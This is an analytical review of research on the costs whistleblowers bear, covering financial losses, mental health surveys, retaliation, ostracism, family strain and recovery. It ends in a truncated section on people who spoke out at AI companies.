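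If 100 whistleblowers each lost $97,000 and received an average of $536,000 in rewards, they would gain $43.9 million as a group. But if only 27 of them received a reward, the other 73 would each have lost $97,000 with no compensation.

Legal fees and tax also reduce the reward. If a lawyer takes a third and tax takes a quarter of the rest, half is left. Whistleblowers who receive a reward wait an average of four years after filing, and discounting for that wait at 3% a year removes 11% of what remains. The original $140,000 is then worth about $62,000, which no longer covers the $97,000 loss, but the corrected average of $536,000 is worth about $238,000 and still covers it.

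A 3% discount understates the effect of waiting for a reward, because whistleblowers' bills come due before the reward arrives. The Justice Department typically investigates for more than two years while the suit remains secret, and a court can dismiss the case if the whistleblower discusses it publicly. So whistleblowers may be unable to explain to a bank or a new employer why they are short of money or out of work. The increase in judgments and liens was largest in the first year, when very few whistleblowers could have received a reward.

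Most whistleblowers can't get a reward even if they are right. The False Claims Act covers fraud against the US government, and the SEC pays only when a tip about a securities violation leads to penalties above $1 million. A hospital physicist who reports dangerous equipment may save lives without producing any money to share. The SEC paid 47 people in the 2024 fiscal year, according to GAO. *Tips on the Rise and Awards in the Billions* (Outten & Golden, 2024) puts that year's payments at more than $255 million, or over $5 million per person on average, and the number of tips at nearly 25,000. The chance of a reward is clearly small, though dividing 47 by 25,000 wouldn't measure it, because cases take years and one person can send many tips.

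Larger rewards bring more people forward. Dey and colleagues found that courts received 6.9% more suits after rulings that increased the potential payment. But a small chance of a large reward may do little to reassure someone who expects to lose their salary. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, a review of research on why people report, describes a study by Oelrich in which the prospect of losing money discouraged reporting more than the prospect of gaining money encouraged it.

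Kenny and colleagues suggest using fines on offending organisations to compensate whistleblowers, including interim payments while they wait for a court to rule. In the example of 100 whistleblowers, 13% of the reward money would cover the losses of all 73 who received nothing. Deciding whom to pay would be difficult, because some of those 73 would have brought weak or mistaken cases, and an interim fund would have to choose before the court ruled.

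## Depression, anxiety and physical illness

Whistleblowers often say that whistleblowing made them ill, and researchers have measured this in three ways that are easy to confuse. Distress means painful feelings such as anger, dread or loneliness. Clinical-level symptoms are severe enough on a standard questionnaire that a clinician would normally consider treatment. A diagnosed disorder, such as major depression, is one that a clinician has identified by assessing the person. A nurse who sleeps badly for a week before giving evidence is distressed, but few clinicians would say she has a disorder.

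Most surveys of whistleblowers measure distress, usually by asking people whether they have suffered. One small Dutch study measured symptoms with standard questionnaires. None of the main surveys used clinical interviews, so they can't show how many whistleblowers have a diagnosable disorder.

### Symptoms among Dutch whistleblowers

*Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers* (Van der Velden, Pecoraro and colleagues, 2018) compared 27 Dutch whistleblowers with several other groups. All 27 had eventually reported to somebody outside their organisation, such as an inspectorate or a journalist. Sixteen had replied to an invitation that an expert group on whistleblowing sent to 31 of its contacts, and the other 11 came through a government advice service.

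The researchers matched each whistleblower with five members of a national survey panel who had the same sex, age group, education level and household type. They didn't match people on employment, because losing a job may be one way whistleblowing does harm. Everyone answered five questions about their mental health over the past month. A "severe" problem meant a score in the worst fifth of all 686 respondents.

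| Group | People | Severe mental health problems | Poor general health | Health worse than a year ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | 27 | 44% | 35% | 33% |
| Matched controls | 135 | 7% | 14% | 13% |
| Cancer patients | 130 | 24% | 65% | 57% |
| People with work disabilities | 194 | 34% | 67% | 39% |
| Physically healthy people | 200 | 4% (probably 9%) | 4% | 7% |

The published figure of 4% for severe problems among healthy people looks like a misprint. A count of 18 people instead of 8 would fit the published odds and bring the total for the five groups to a fifth of the 686.

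Severe problems were six times as common among the whistleblowers as among their matched controls. They were nearly twice as common among the whistleblowers as among cancer patients, but that gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, employment and other differences. The researchers describe these two groups as similar, but 27 whistleblowers were too few to establish whether the groups differed. The cancer patients were also much older, with 65% aged 65 or over, compared with 7% of the whistleblowers.

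In the comparison with people who had work disabilities, the raw rates of 44% and 34% are close enough for chance to explain the difference. The difference became statistically significant only after adjustments, including one for whether people had a paid job. Nobody in the disability group had one, so the adjusted result relies on a guess about how they would have felt in work.

The whistleblowers also filled in a longer questionnaire about specific symptoms in the past week. Its cutoffs are set so that about 20% of the general population score as severe or worse on each scale, and about 5% reach the clinical level.

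| Symptoms | Severe or very severe | Clinical level |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 54% | 35% |
| Sleeping problems | 52% | 22% |
| Distrust and sensitivity to other people | 50% | 17% |
| Anxiety | 46% | 19% |
| Agoraphobia (fear of public places or crowds) | 33% | 19% |
| At least one of these | 85% | 48% |

The 48% who reached the clinical level on at least one scale are stronger evidence than the study's best-known result, the 85% with at least one severe score. Using five scales gives each person five chances to score badly. If the scales were unrelated, 67% of ordinary people would have at least one severe score, and 23% would reach the clinical level on at least one. Because the symptoms overlap, the normal rates are lower, somewhere between 20% and 67% for severe symptoms and between 5% and 23% for clinical ones. The 48% is therefore at least twice the normal rate. However, the norms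 come from a Dutch sample described in a 1986 manual, and people may have become more willing to admit to symptoms since then.

Eight of the 13 whistleblowers with clinical-level symptoms had been in contact with mental health services in the past year. Twenty-two of the full group of 27 had seen their general practitioner, and 15 of those said the visits had to do with whistleblowing.

The difference between the whistleblowers and the matched controls is too large to be likely luck, but with a sample of only 27, the margin of error on the 44% runs from roughly 25% to 65%. A bigger concern is that the study recruited through whistleblower organisations, which may reach people with severe problems more readily than other whistleblowers. They would have to do so about ten times as readily for recruitment alone to explain the gap. If they did so five times as readily, the true rate would be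 about 14%, still nearly double the controls' rate. The study is therefore good evidence that some external whistleblowers have serious mental health problems, but weak evidence of how many do.

### Other surveys of whistleblowers' health

The Dutch results are consistent with earlier surveys in which whistleblowers described their own health. Among the people Rothschild recruited through a support line, 84% reported severe depression or anxiety and 69% reported declining physical health, though neither was measured on a clinical scale.

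*Whistleblowing: a health issue* (Lennane, 1993), published in the *British Medical Journal*, described 35 people who had contacted the support group Whistleblowers Australia after a publicity campaign. They had exposed corruption or danger to the public between a few months and more than 20 years earlier. Twenty-nine of them had an average of 5.3 stress-related symptoms each at first and 3.6 when surveyed. *The canary down the mine* (Lennane, 1995), a later conference paper, lists the most common symptoms as poor sleep, anxiety, panic attacks, depression and feelings of guilt. Others included palpitations, stomach trouble, hair loss and tremor.

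Fifteen of the 35 whistleblowers were taking long-term medication they had not taken before, for depression, stomach ulcers or high blood pressure. Prescriptions are better evidence of illness than a list of symptoms, because a doctor had to agree that something was wrong. But in as long as 20 years, some people would have developed high blood pressure anyway, and Lennane had no comparison group to show how many.

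McDonald (1999) recruited participants for *Reporting misconduct* in a less biased way. The nursing board of Western Australia drew 500 names at random from its register and posted a questionnaire to each nurse. Only 100 replied, of whom 95 were eligible. Seventy of these called themselves whistleblowers, and 25 had noticed misconduct but stayed silent. It seems unlikely that nurses who report misconduct outnumber those who stay silent by nearly three to one, so nurses who had reported it were probably more likely to reply.

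In a 2002 paper, McDonald and Ahern reported that 94% of these whistleblowers had stress-related emotional problems and 70% had physical problems. The questionnaire covered common complaints such as headaches, backache and anger, so these figures measure distress. The nurses who stayed silent also suffered. McDonald concluded that being caught up in such a situation may cause physical and emotional problems whether or not the nurse reports it, and that silence may bring more guilt than speaking up.

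In Kenny and colleagues' survey of 92 people who had left their role, 66% said their mental health had become worse or much worse, and 67% said the same of their physical health. Respondents paid an average of £1,126 a year of their own money for physical care related to the disclosure and £1,036 for mental health support. Every respondent attributed the changes in their health to the disclosure. This is hard to accept fully for physical health, because the respondents' costs had built up over about nine years, and in the Dutch study 13% of the matched controls said their health had declined in a single year.

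The survey that is probably most representative of people who go public comes from South Korea. For *The Negative Health Effects of External Whistleblowing*, Park and Lewis (2018) searched a newspaper database for everyone the press had identified as a whistleblower since 1990. They found 157 people, obtained contact details for 143 and received answers from 127. Four-fifths of those on the list took part, so whistleblowers in poor health can't have distorted the sample by volunteering in large numbers. But everyone on the list had been in the news, so the results don't apply to people whose names stayed private.

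On average, the respondents had spoken out about six years earlier. They rated whether they had experienced each of 36 problems in the past six months, on a scale from 1 (do not agree at all) to 5 (completely agree). Emotional problems scored highest, averaging 3.1, compared with 2.8 for physical problems, 2.7 for trouble with memory and concentration, and 2.6 for behaviour such as heavier drinking or avoiding people. Anger, fatigue and feeling like a victim scored particularly high. Depression averaged 2.9, close to the middle of the scale.

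These scores describe distress and have no clinical cut-off. They are also more moderate than the support-group surveys would lead one to expect. An average near the middle could mean that most people were mildly depressed, or that some were severely depressed and others were fine. The ratings varied widely, so there were probably many people at both ends.

### How long the symptoms last

In the Dutch study, people who had reported before 2012 had about the same rates of health problems in 2016 as those who had reported later. Tilburg University's *Whistleblowers often suffer from severe psychological problems* (2018), a press release about the study, took this as a sign that many whistleblowers have chronic problems. But each group had only about 13 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a gradual improvement.

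Park and Lewis found a small improvement over time. Emotional problems scored about 0.04 points lower for each additional year since the disclosure, so ten years would bring a person from 3.1 to about 2.7. Trouble with memory and concentration showed no clear improvement. By their own recollection, Lennane's respondents had about a third fewer symptoms than at the start. All three studies are consistent with slow, partial improvement, though none of them tracked the same people over time.

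### Post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a condition in which somebody keeps reliving a traumatic event, avoids reminders of it and stays constantly on guard. Nurses interviewed by Peters and other researchers described nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts, according to Medical Xpress (2011). These are typical symptoms of PTSD, but American diagnostic criteria also require exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. Dismissal or ostracism would not normally qualify, though a death threat might. Lennane wrote that some whistleblowers had received death threats.

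Researchers sometimes blur the distinction between having PTSD and having similar symptoms. Bjørkelo's article *Workplace bullying after whistleblowing* (2013) links retaliation with bullying and poor health. Park and Lewis cite it when they write that some whistleblowers have PTSD. Kenny, Fotaki and Scriver (2018), in *Mental Heath as a Weapon*, cite the same article but describe symptoms "analogous to" PTSD. Their wording is safer, since the surveys of whistleblowers' health don't provide a rate of diagnosed PTSD.

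Seventeen of Lennane's 35 respondents had considered suicide. Some of the 58 people Kenny and colleagues interviewed for their study of costs had attempted it, but the researchers don't say how many. In South Korea, agreement with a statement about suicidal feelings averaged 2.4 on a five-point scale among people who had been fired and 1.9 among the rest. Both averages are low, but the feelings are a serious matter for those who scored near the top of the scale.

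These figures can't be used to estimate whistleblowers' risk of suicide. Lennane's respondents had come to a support group, and she did not survey similar people who had never reported anything. Surveys also miss anyone who has died. The figures are still a good reason for doctors to ask whistleblowers about suicide. Van der Velden and colleagues recommend that general practitioners screen patients they know to be whistleblowers for mental health problems.

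### Whether retaliation causes the illness

The usual explanation for these findings is that employers make whistleblowers ill by retaliating against them. MacLennan (2024), in *The mental health effects of whistleblowing*, drew on experience of working with whistleblowers in several industries to argue that retaliation destroys most of their lives. Yet MacLennan also called for more research into how one leads to the other. The argument needs three premises:

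1. The whistleblowers were in normal health before they reported.
2. Retaliation did the harm, rather than the wrongdoing, an investigation or a lawsuit.
3. Unemployment alone does not explain the harm.

**Earlier health.** None of the surveys measured people's health before they reported wrongdoing. Van der Velden and colleagues think it highly unlikely that more than 80% of their whistleblowers already had such problems. They are surely right, but earlier illness could explain part of the gap with the matched controls even if only a quarter of the whistleblowers had been ill beforehand.

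Earlier illness could plausibly matter. *Workplace bullying of psychiatric trainees* (2025), a systematic review, notes that staff who are already anxious or depressed may be quicker to describe behaviour as bullying, and that bullies may pick on them. The same could be true of retaliation. But 15 of Lennane's respondents had new prescriptions, which suggests a real change in health. The premise is probably true of most whistleblowers, but nobody has shown it properly.

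*What determines the 'culture of silence'?* (2025) surveyed staff and doctoral students at a Swedish university about sexual harassment. Its comparison group of people who encountered wrongdoing and kept quiet is much larger than McDonald's group of silent nurses. Of the 81 people who had reported harassment, 37% had poor mental health on a standard questionnaire, compared with 38% of the 383 who had not reported it. The study found no link between reporting and poor mental health among students either.

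The margin of error on that one-point difference is about 12 points, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. But the result is far from the sixfold gap in the Dutch study. It suggests that reporting itself need not damage mental health, and that people with poor mental health are no more likely to report. Reporting harassment differs from most whistleblowing because the person reporting is often the victim. The Swedish respondents were also still at the university, whereas the Dutch whistleblowers had all gone outside their organisation, and most described very negative effects on their work and income.

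In *Experiences and support needs of psychiatrists under investigation* (2025), psychiatrists whom British authorities had investigated described depression, insomnia, high blood pressure and symptoms of PTSD. Some had felt actively suicidal. These symptoms are almost the same as those Lennane listed, but these doctors were studied because they had been investigated, not because they had reported anyone. For *The emotional sequelae of whistleblowing*, Peters, Luck and colleagues interviewed people on both sides of a complaint because either side may suffer.

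A long dispute seems to be worse for mental health than a short one. Greaves and McGlone (2012), in *The Health Consequences of Speaking Out*, interviewed 11 people through Whistleblowers Australia, all of whom reported harm to their mental health. Those who coped best had cases that ended fairly quickly, or had planned how to leave their employer. Many of the 11 thought about their case all day and night. An employer that drags out a case in retaliation could have that effect, but so could a slow, honest investigation.

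The best evidence that retaliation makes whistleblowers ill is the order of events. Twenty-nine of Lennane's 35 respondents said that victimisation began immediately after their first internal complaint, and ten later resigned or retired early because it had made them ill. This is convincing for those ten people, but showing that retaliation generally harms health would require comparing whistleblowers who suffered retaliation with others who made similar reports but did not suffer it. None of the main health surveys made this comparison.

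**Unemployment.** People without work tend to have more depression than people with jobs, even if they have never reported anything. Dismissed whistleblowers might therefore be no worse off than anybody else who loses a job. The Dutch figures allow a rough test. When the survey took place, 37% of the whistleblowers and 24% of the matched controls had no paid work. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all ten controls with severe problems were among the 33 without a job. The rate among jobless controls would then be 30%. Applying it to the whistleblowers gives:

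*37% without a job × 30% with severe problems ≈ 11%*

The actual figure was 44%, so a lack of paid work at the time of the survey explains at most a small part of the difference. But a whistleblower who had spent three years out of work and then found a job counts as employed in this test. Being dismissed and shut out of a profession is probably also more depressing than choosing to stay at home with children.

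Income may matter more to whistleblowers' health than the job itself. In the South Korean survey, the 81 dismissed whistleblowers scored worse than the other 46 on all 36 problems, though only seven of the differences were statistically significant. Once Park and Lewis accounted for household income, dismissal no longer had a clear effect on any of the four types of problem, but income did. Each step down the income scale, roughly $870 a month, was associated with emotional problems about 0.2 points worse, a difference as large as that made by five years of recovery.

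If a dismissal moves a family two steps down the income scale, the results would predict an increase of about 0.4 points from lost income and 0.16 from the dismissal itself, though the 0.16 could easily be zero. Dismissal can still do harm, since it is often the reason the income fell. The results support the researchers' suggestion that protecting whistleblowers from a sudden loss of income could be more important than giving them a right to claim unfair dismissal. But illness also stops people earning, which may explain some of the link between low income and poor health.

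The evidence makes it likely that reporting serious wrongdoing outside an organisation, together with its consequences, damages many people's health. Retaliation is plausibly the main cause, but that is much less certain, because lost income and years of dispute could account for a large share of the harm.

### Mental health labels as retaliation

According to Lennane, employers typically say that a whistleblower who falls ill has a personality disorder, is faking the illness for compensation, was ill beforehand or is simply a troublemaker. Some of these explanations resemble questions a careful researcher has to ask, but an employer can use them to avoid discussing the wrongdoing.

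For *Mental Heath as a Weapon*, Kenny and colleagues interviewed 22 whistleblowers in the United States and Europe, recruited through online searches, advocacy groups and personal introductions. One of them, Peter, a senior risk executive at a British bank, had repeatedly warned about dangerous lending before the bank made him redundant. The bank then had its own audit firm prepare a supposedly independent report on his allegations. The report instead focused on Peter, describing him as unreasonable and overly emotional. He was devastated, began drinking heavily and stopped sleeping.

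His case shows how an employer can punish somebody, causing distress, and then present that distress as a reason to doubt the original report. To win damages in court for psychological injury, whistleblowers have to prove that they were badly affected, and the employer can use the same evidence to portray them as unreliable.

A whistleblower's depression or anxiety is usually a poor reason to doubt their report. A copy of a false invoice is equally good evidence whether or not the accountant who supplied it is depressed. Mental health could matter if a case rested entirely on one person's memory of a conversation, but even then most people with depression or anxiety can accurately report what they heard.

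Tudor, who had also worked at a bank, was already ill when his employer wanted an independent psychiatrist to assess him. He said it sent him to specialists in legal disputes instead of doctors who treat patients, and that one of them had made a career of writing reports that dismissed PTSD. Ernst had released data on tax evasion through a Swiss bank. Prosecutors demanded that court-appointed psychiatrists evaluate him three times. He refused, partly because he could not bring a lawyer or an independent psychologist.

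Van der Velden and colleagues cite a review by McDonald and Ahern in which the share of whistleblowers sent to a psychiatrist as a reprisal ranged from 10% to 42% across studies. More recently, the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, surveyed its members in Scotland and received 436 responses. The Herald reported that doctors with experience of whistleblowing described bullying, blacklisting and having their sanity questioned. In the BMA's *Bullied and blacklisted*, one doctor described complainants being "interrogated while in tears". Neither The Herald nor the BMA piece gives the share whose sanity was questioned.

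A manager may also refer an employee to an occupational health doctor out of concern. If the employee is crying at her desk, failing to refer her could be negligent. A fair test is whether the manager would have done the same for a colleague with the same symptoms who had not reported anything. It also helps to know who chose the doctor, who will read the report, and whether the aim is to treat the employee or to judge her credibility. One person Greaves and McGlone interviewed thought well of the psychologist their employer had appointed, but worried that the employer was hearing about their confidential sessions.

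Fear of being labelled mentally unstable leads people to hide their symptoms. Tudor had been ill with depression for three years, but he and his wife told friends only that he had taken a redundancy package. Peter and Ernst tried to suppress their anger because they thought others would see it as a sign of instability. Greaves and McGlone's interviewees wanted to avoid even prescribed medication because of the stigma, and several warned against self-medicating with alcohol.

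This secrecy also affects the research. Many participants in *Mental Heath as a Weapon* would discuss their mental health only off the record, although Kenny and colleagues had promised them anonymity. Whistleblowers who are still fighting a case may therefore understate their symptoms in a survey, while those seeking damages have a reason to emphasize them. Kenny and colleagues had also filed every account of stress under "mental health", and wondered whether they had encouraged people to see ordinary suffering as illness.

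Some whistleblowers gave up their disputes because of the strain. Peter, Tudor and a third interviewee, Michael, who had reported money laundering at an American firm, stopped trying to expose the wrongdoing and accepted settlements.

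## Ostracism, family strain and recovery

Ostracism means that colleagues, friends or a professional community ignore or avoid someone. A nurse is being ostracised if her colleagues fall silent when she enters the staff room and stop asking her to lunch. Bullying involves hostile acts, such as mocking her. Teams often exclude people as an informal punishment for unethical behaviour, according to Meral, Heerdink and van Kleef (2025), in *The Dark(er) Side of Ostracizing Wrongdoers*. Whistleblowers can also be excluded for reporting such behaviour.

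Colleagues may also stay away because they are afraid. A man who privately agrees with the whistleblower might stop having coffee with her because he thinks their manager is watching. She loses his company at work, but he may still phone her in the evening and may start joining her again once the manager leaves. McGlynn and Richardson (2014) called this pattern "private support, public alienation" in their research on American college sport, one of the studies that Edirisinghe and colleagues reviewed.

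### How often people shun whistleblowers

Some of the best figures come from US federal employees. For the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011), researchers sent a survey to a random sample of almost 72,000 of them in 2010, and 58% replied. About 400 said that management had punished or threatened them in the past year for reporting something. Shunning was the most common reprisal they described, as it had been in a similar survey in 1992:

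| Reprisal experienced | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Shunning by co-workers or managers | 49% | 64% |
| Verbal harassment or intimidation | 48% | 54% |
| Poor performance appraisal | 48% | 50% |
| Less desirable or less important duties | 36% | 46% |
| Denial of promotion | 19% | 39% |
| Dismissal | 1% | 9% |

The dismissal figures are of little use because the survey went only to current federal employees. The other figures cover only the minority who described reprisals or threats. Among employees whose agency knew about their report, 36% described a reprisal or threat, so roughly 23% (36% × 64%) were shunned. Most people who reported something said that nobody had identified them. If none of them were shunned over the report, the rate among everyone who reported something falls to about 10%.

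Of the identified reporters, 44% said nothing happened to them, and 7% said management gave them credit. While 29% said their supervisor was unhappy with them, 18% said their co-workers were. Much of the shunning therefore probably came from managers, or from co-workers who had nothing against the whistleblower but wanted to stay out of trouble. The survey put shunning by any of these people in one category.

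Colleagues with no stake in the wrongdoing may still turn against the person who reports it. Edirisinghe and colleagues' review includes two experiments by Curtis and colleagues (2021), in which participants played an employee who sees a theft and then sees a co-worker report it. In both, participants were more willing to ostracise the whistleblower than the thief. Those who judged the report more harshly tended to like the whistleblower less, and were then more willing to exclude them. However, the experiments measured intentions towards an imaginary person, whereas real colleagues usually know whether the whistleblower is kind and whether the thief has been stealing from them too.

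Exclusion can also come before the report. *If You Can't Join 'Em, Report 'Em* argues that members of a team hiding wrongdoing feel less pressure to keep quiet if the team has already ostracised them, since they have fewer relationships to lose. If so, a survey of whether colleagues avoid whistleblowers would count some isolation as a result of the report when it was partly a cause.

### Why being ignored hurts

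Psychologists have often studied exclusion with Cyberball, a computer game in which the participant tosses a ball with two other players. The computer secretly controls both, and after a few throws they stop passing to the participant. People left out report lower self-esteem, less sense of belonging and control, and a weaker feeling that their existence matters. Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004) found the same effects even when participants knew they were playing against a computer.

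A ball game lasting a few minutes can't show how months of silence affect someone. The effect at work may well be worse, because people rely on their colleagues for information and help as well as company. Ostracism is also harder to challenge than a false accusation, because if a whistleblower complains that nobody says good morning, her colleagues can reply that they were busy.

The harm probably depends on how much of a person's life the exclusion covers. Schaafsma writes that in traditional Balinese society, the most severe punishment for breaking customary law is that the whole village ignores the offender and bans them from its temples. Most whistleblowers have relatives and friends with no connection to their employer, but someone who has worked for the same organisation for 20 years and met most of their friends there is closer to the Balinese case.

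### Losing trust in how the world works

In *Whistleblowers*, Alford (2001), a professor of government, argued that many whistleblowers can no longer believe things they had always taken for granted, such as that the law protects people who do the right thing, or that somebody in charge will act once they know the truth. If he is right, a new job at the old salary would not repair that loss of trust, because the whistleblower may not trust the new employer either.

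According to *Overcoming stigma* (Foxley, 2019), Alford also thought that organisations treat whistleblowers as outsiders, and "sacrifice" them, to stop a sense of ethical responsibility from spreading to everybody else. On this view, being polite or having good evidence does little to protect whistleblowers, because the threat is that others might copy them. That seems too sweeping, since nothing happened to 44% of identified reporters in the federal survey. Many organisations evidently don't feel so threatened, at least by ordinary reports.

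Alford's description of the loss itself has better support. Edirisinghe and colleagues list self-doubt, loss of purpose and uncertainty about whom to trust among the effects researchers have found. Kim, one of 14 British whistleblowers Foxley interviewed in 2017, said "You lose your identity" and described losing the upstanding and committed professional she thought she was.

The main objection is that Alford's subjects came largely from a support group, and people who have stopped thinking about their case have little reason to keep attending one. Foxley's sample has a similar problem, since it came from personal contacts and a network run by Whistleblowers UK. Foxley was also a whistleblower. Interviewees said this made it easier to talk openly, but it may also have influenced what they emphasised.

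This objection mainly weakens the claim that "many" whistleblowers lose their trust in the world. A support group is a poor sample for estimating how common that loss is, but it is still a reasonable source on what the loss is like.

It is also hard to say how much of the lost trust is a harm. Whistleblowers who expected OSHA to vindicate them, and then learned how rarely it finds for the worker, have corrected a false belief. That may be painful, but it could help them advise later whistleblowers. The harm is greater if they also come to distrust friends and employers who have given them no reason to.

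### Families

Interviewers often hear that whistleblowing damaged a family. Two-thirds of the studies in Edirisinghe and colleagues' review that looked at people outside the organisation found harm to whistleblowers' relatives, including threats, illness and lost jobs, though this doesn't mean that two-thirds of families suffer. One whistleblower in McGlynn and Richardson's research said their spouse had tried to take the children away. A researcher writing for Social Science Space recalled spouses and children who said the experience had fragmented their identity as a family. Some of the whistleblowers had wondered for years whether exposing the wrongdoing was worth the harm to their relatives.

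Dey and colleagues mention that the Horuragi Foundation, a South Korean group that protects whistleblowers, interviewed 42 people in 2013. Several described divorces, but the interviews had no comparison group, so they don't show whether whistleblowing made divorce more likely.

Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with matched controls in 86 pairs and found no difference in divorces, traffic violations or legal offences. They included the last two because earlier work had linked stress to bad driving and crime. They concluded that "no rank experiences social costs from whistleblowing".

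86 pairs are far too few to establish that. If ten of the 86 colleagues divorced within ten years, about 20 of the whistleblowers would have to divorce for the difference to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed an increase from 10 to 15. Among all 1,168 whistleblowers with background checks, divorces were less common in the five and ten years after the suit than before it. That may only be because the whistleblowers were getting older, since long-married couples are less likely to divorce.

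Public records also miss most of what people describe in interviews. An unmarried couple can separate without leaving any record, and a married couple may stay together because they can't afford two homes. Court records don't show that a daughter has stopped calling or that friends have stopped inviting someone out. Traffic violations could even fall when someone is struggling, because people who are lonely and out of work may drive less. To detect loneliness or estrangement, researchers would have to ask both members of each pair how often they see their relatives and whom they could call in a crisis.

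Whistleblowing can strain a family in ways that divorce records don't show, as it did Richard Bowen's. Bowen credits a steadfast marriage and religious faith with getting him through his dispute with Citigroup. According to the University of Galway, his health insurance continued for some time after he left, and it paid for surgery on a ruptured colon that nearly killed him. It had run out by the time his son needed brain surgery, which put a heavy strain on the family's finances.

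Some marriages may also grow stronger. Foxley's interviewees said support from a partner, family and close friends was what most helped them cope, and one, Ian, doubted he could have survived without his wife. If whistleblowing breaks up some couples and brings others closer, its average effect on divorce could be near zero even though it changes many marriages.

### Whether they would do it again

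Nobody has a reliable figure for how many whistleblowers would report again. The closest comes from the 1995 misconduct survey, in which three-quarters of the scientists said they wouldn't hesitate to do so, even after retaliation. But their allegations had all succeeded, and people whose reports failed may feel differently.

One of Foxley's interviewees said, "I would definitely do it again: it's the right thing to do." Yet none of the 14 began by saying they were proud of what they had done, and most said they had no choice. A person who believes that will probably say they would report again however badly it went. Because that answer reflects their conscience, we can learn very little from it about how much they lost by reporting. People may also find it hard to admit, even to themselves, that they gave up a career for nothing.

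Whistleblowers can also regret doing too little. After the Oklahoma bank fired Bowen in the 1980s, he felt he should have fought harder. He fought much harder at Citigroup and was left frustrated that regulators had not acted. He now says he doesn't condemn anyone who sees wrongdoing and keeps quiet, but he advises them to leave the company before they become complicit.

### Annie Norman's eleven years

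The slow recovery of Annie Norman, the Scottish nurse whose employer redeployed her nine times, is one of the best documented. Her case began in November 2010 with what she considered a routine call to her own ward. A formal investigation later found no evidence of bullying.

The line manager who had questioned Norman's practice left after 12 months, but mediation failed, Norman went on sick leave, and the moves continued. She had new colleagues about every nine months, which would have made it hard to keep friendships at work even if everyone was friendly. She had a serious mental health breakdown, and nobody apologised to her.

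Her family, friends and a union representative supported her throughout. She also met other whistleblowers through a campaign called Patients First, and they taught her how to take her case to her Member of the Scottish Parliament, which was important in resolving it. In 2018 she got a permanent post in the infection prevention team, where her managers were compassionate. Three years later she received compensation for the harm to her health. She now speaks at workshops about how to raise concerns safely.

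One year after her report, Norman was in the middle of a dispute, and after five years she was still being moved around. At ten years she had a secure job but no compensation. Edirisinghe and colleagues found that good outcomes, such as an apology or an invitation to review the employer's whistleblowing policy, mostly come late. Yet only four of the 34 studies they reviewed followed events over time, all with a gap of three years. Studies that short would miss almost everything that went right for Norman. They would also miss lasting harm, such as that of one whistleblower in the review who still felt anxious about being dismissed seven years later.

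### What helps people recover

Most of Foxley's interviewees said the best help came from groups of people who had been through something similar. Many also used exercise to cope with stress, and found relief in telling or writing their story. Coverage of their disclosure by a respected news organisation helped too, because it reassured them that they weren't mad. These accounts don't show that a support group would help a typical whistleblower, since people who dislike such groups stop going and Foxley was unlikely to meet them. But the benefit is plausible, particularly for somebody whose colleagues have stopped speaking to them.

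Outside support seems to do less about hostility within the workplace. A campaigner can find a whistleblower a lawyer but can't stop colleagues from shunning them. Park and colleagues (2020), as described by Edirisinghe and colleagues, found that help from government agencies and campaign groups did not clearly reduce bullying by colleagues.

Meaningful work can replace some of what a whistleblower has lost. Bowen said the university where he had begun teaching "gave me a base", and credited it with what sanity he had left. Norman's new post provided colleagues as well as a salary. Work that draws on the experience of whistleblowing, such as her workshops, may also help people feel that the experience served a purpose. But somebody who talks about their case for a living may find it harder to leave behind.

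### When the label fades

A stigma is a mark that leads other people to discredit or avoid someone. Most of Foxley's interviewees still felt stigmatized, but they expressed no shame or guilt. Foxley proposed calling whistleblowers "supranormal", meaning that they follow society's stated rules more closely than most people do. The term is flattering, and Foxley is also a whistleblower. It doesn't fit people who report something out of spite or for a reward.

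*Motive Attributions Shape Judgments of Whistleblowers' Moral Characters* (Brotzeller, van Houwelingen and colleagues, 2025) argues that people's guesses about a whistleblower's motive explain why some see a hero and others a traitor. Its 201 participants mainly suggested four motives: helping others, harming a rival, benefiting oneself and doing one's duty. If so, a new employer could admire a whistleblower whose old department considers them a traitor.

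*Resistance Will Be Futile* makes a similar point by comparing a person who accepted the label "whistleblower" with another who eventually rejected it. The label helped the first person get support, and it proved temporary for the second. Two cases can show that the stigma needn't last, but not how often it fades. For Cathy Scharf, who exposed money laundering at a bank in Utah, the label became an asset. She told the story at a dinner for her new bank's board of directors, who listened closely. By then the authorities had charged 12 men, so the directors had good reason to believe her.

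### Who gets believed and supported

Recovery may be harder for whistleblowers whom people are slower to believe. In *Whistleblowing as disclosure injustice*, Kenny and Batishcheva (2025) distinguish two disadvantages. Some whistleblowers may seem less credible to listeners because of who they are, and some may get less support from institutions. A junior nurse and a senior surgeon could report the same error with the same evidence, and the hospital might question only the nurse's competence. Kenny and Batishcheva analysed gender and suggested that race, class and ethnicity could matter in the same way.

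The evidence on gender is mixed. Garrick (2026), in *Whistle-sister in the fight against corruption*, argues that women face greater doubts about their credibility and suffer disproportionate harm to their mental health. Garrick works for Whistleblowers of America, a support organisation whose contacts are likely to include many of the worst cases. Rehg and colleagues (2008), whose study is also in Edirisinghe and colleagues' review, found that a whistleblower's power was more closely linked to retaliation among men than among women, possibly because a senior position protects men better than it protects women. But in the 2010 federal survey, gender, age and salary (only a rough guide to class) made no apparent difference to how people reacted to identified reporters, although the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board warned that the group was too small for reliable comparisons.

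Allies may make up for some of these disadvantages. Kenny and Batishcheva found that "collective shields", in which others stand with the whistleblower, help people who would otherwise be easy to punish. Kenny and Gaffney studied Chris Smalls, a Black warehouse worker who spoke out at Amazon. Over three weeks, the company's attempts to belittle him caused a media backlash that hurt the company. In an article published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Kenny wrote that insiders who succeed in raising the alarm often have partners who amplify their message and help to protect them. Seeking such partners is good advice for somebody planning a disclosure, but Smalls had the attention of the national press, which most people who report a problem at work never get.

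## What happened to people who spoke out at AI companies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies. Its 2026 review describes six people who spoke out under their own names at AI and technology companies. According to AIWI, three of them founded organisations that now work on AI accountability, one still works for the company he criticised, and one has won in court but can't find a job.

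| Person and employer | What they disclosed | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Executives had blocked a paper on the risks of language models | Founded a research institute |
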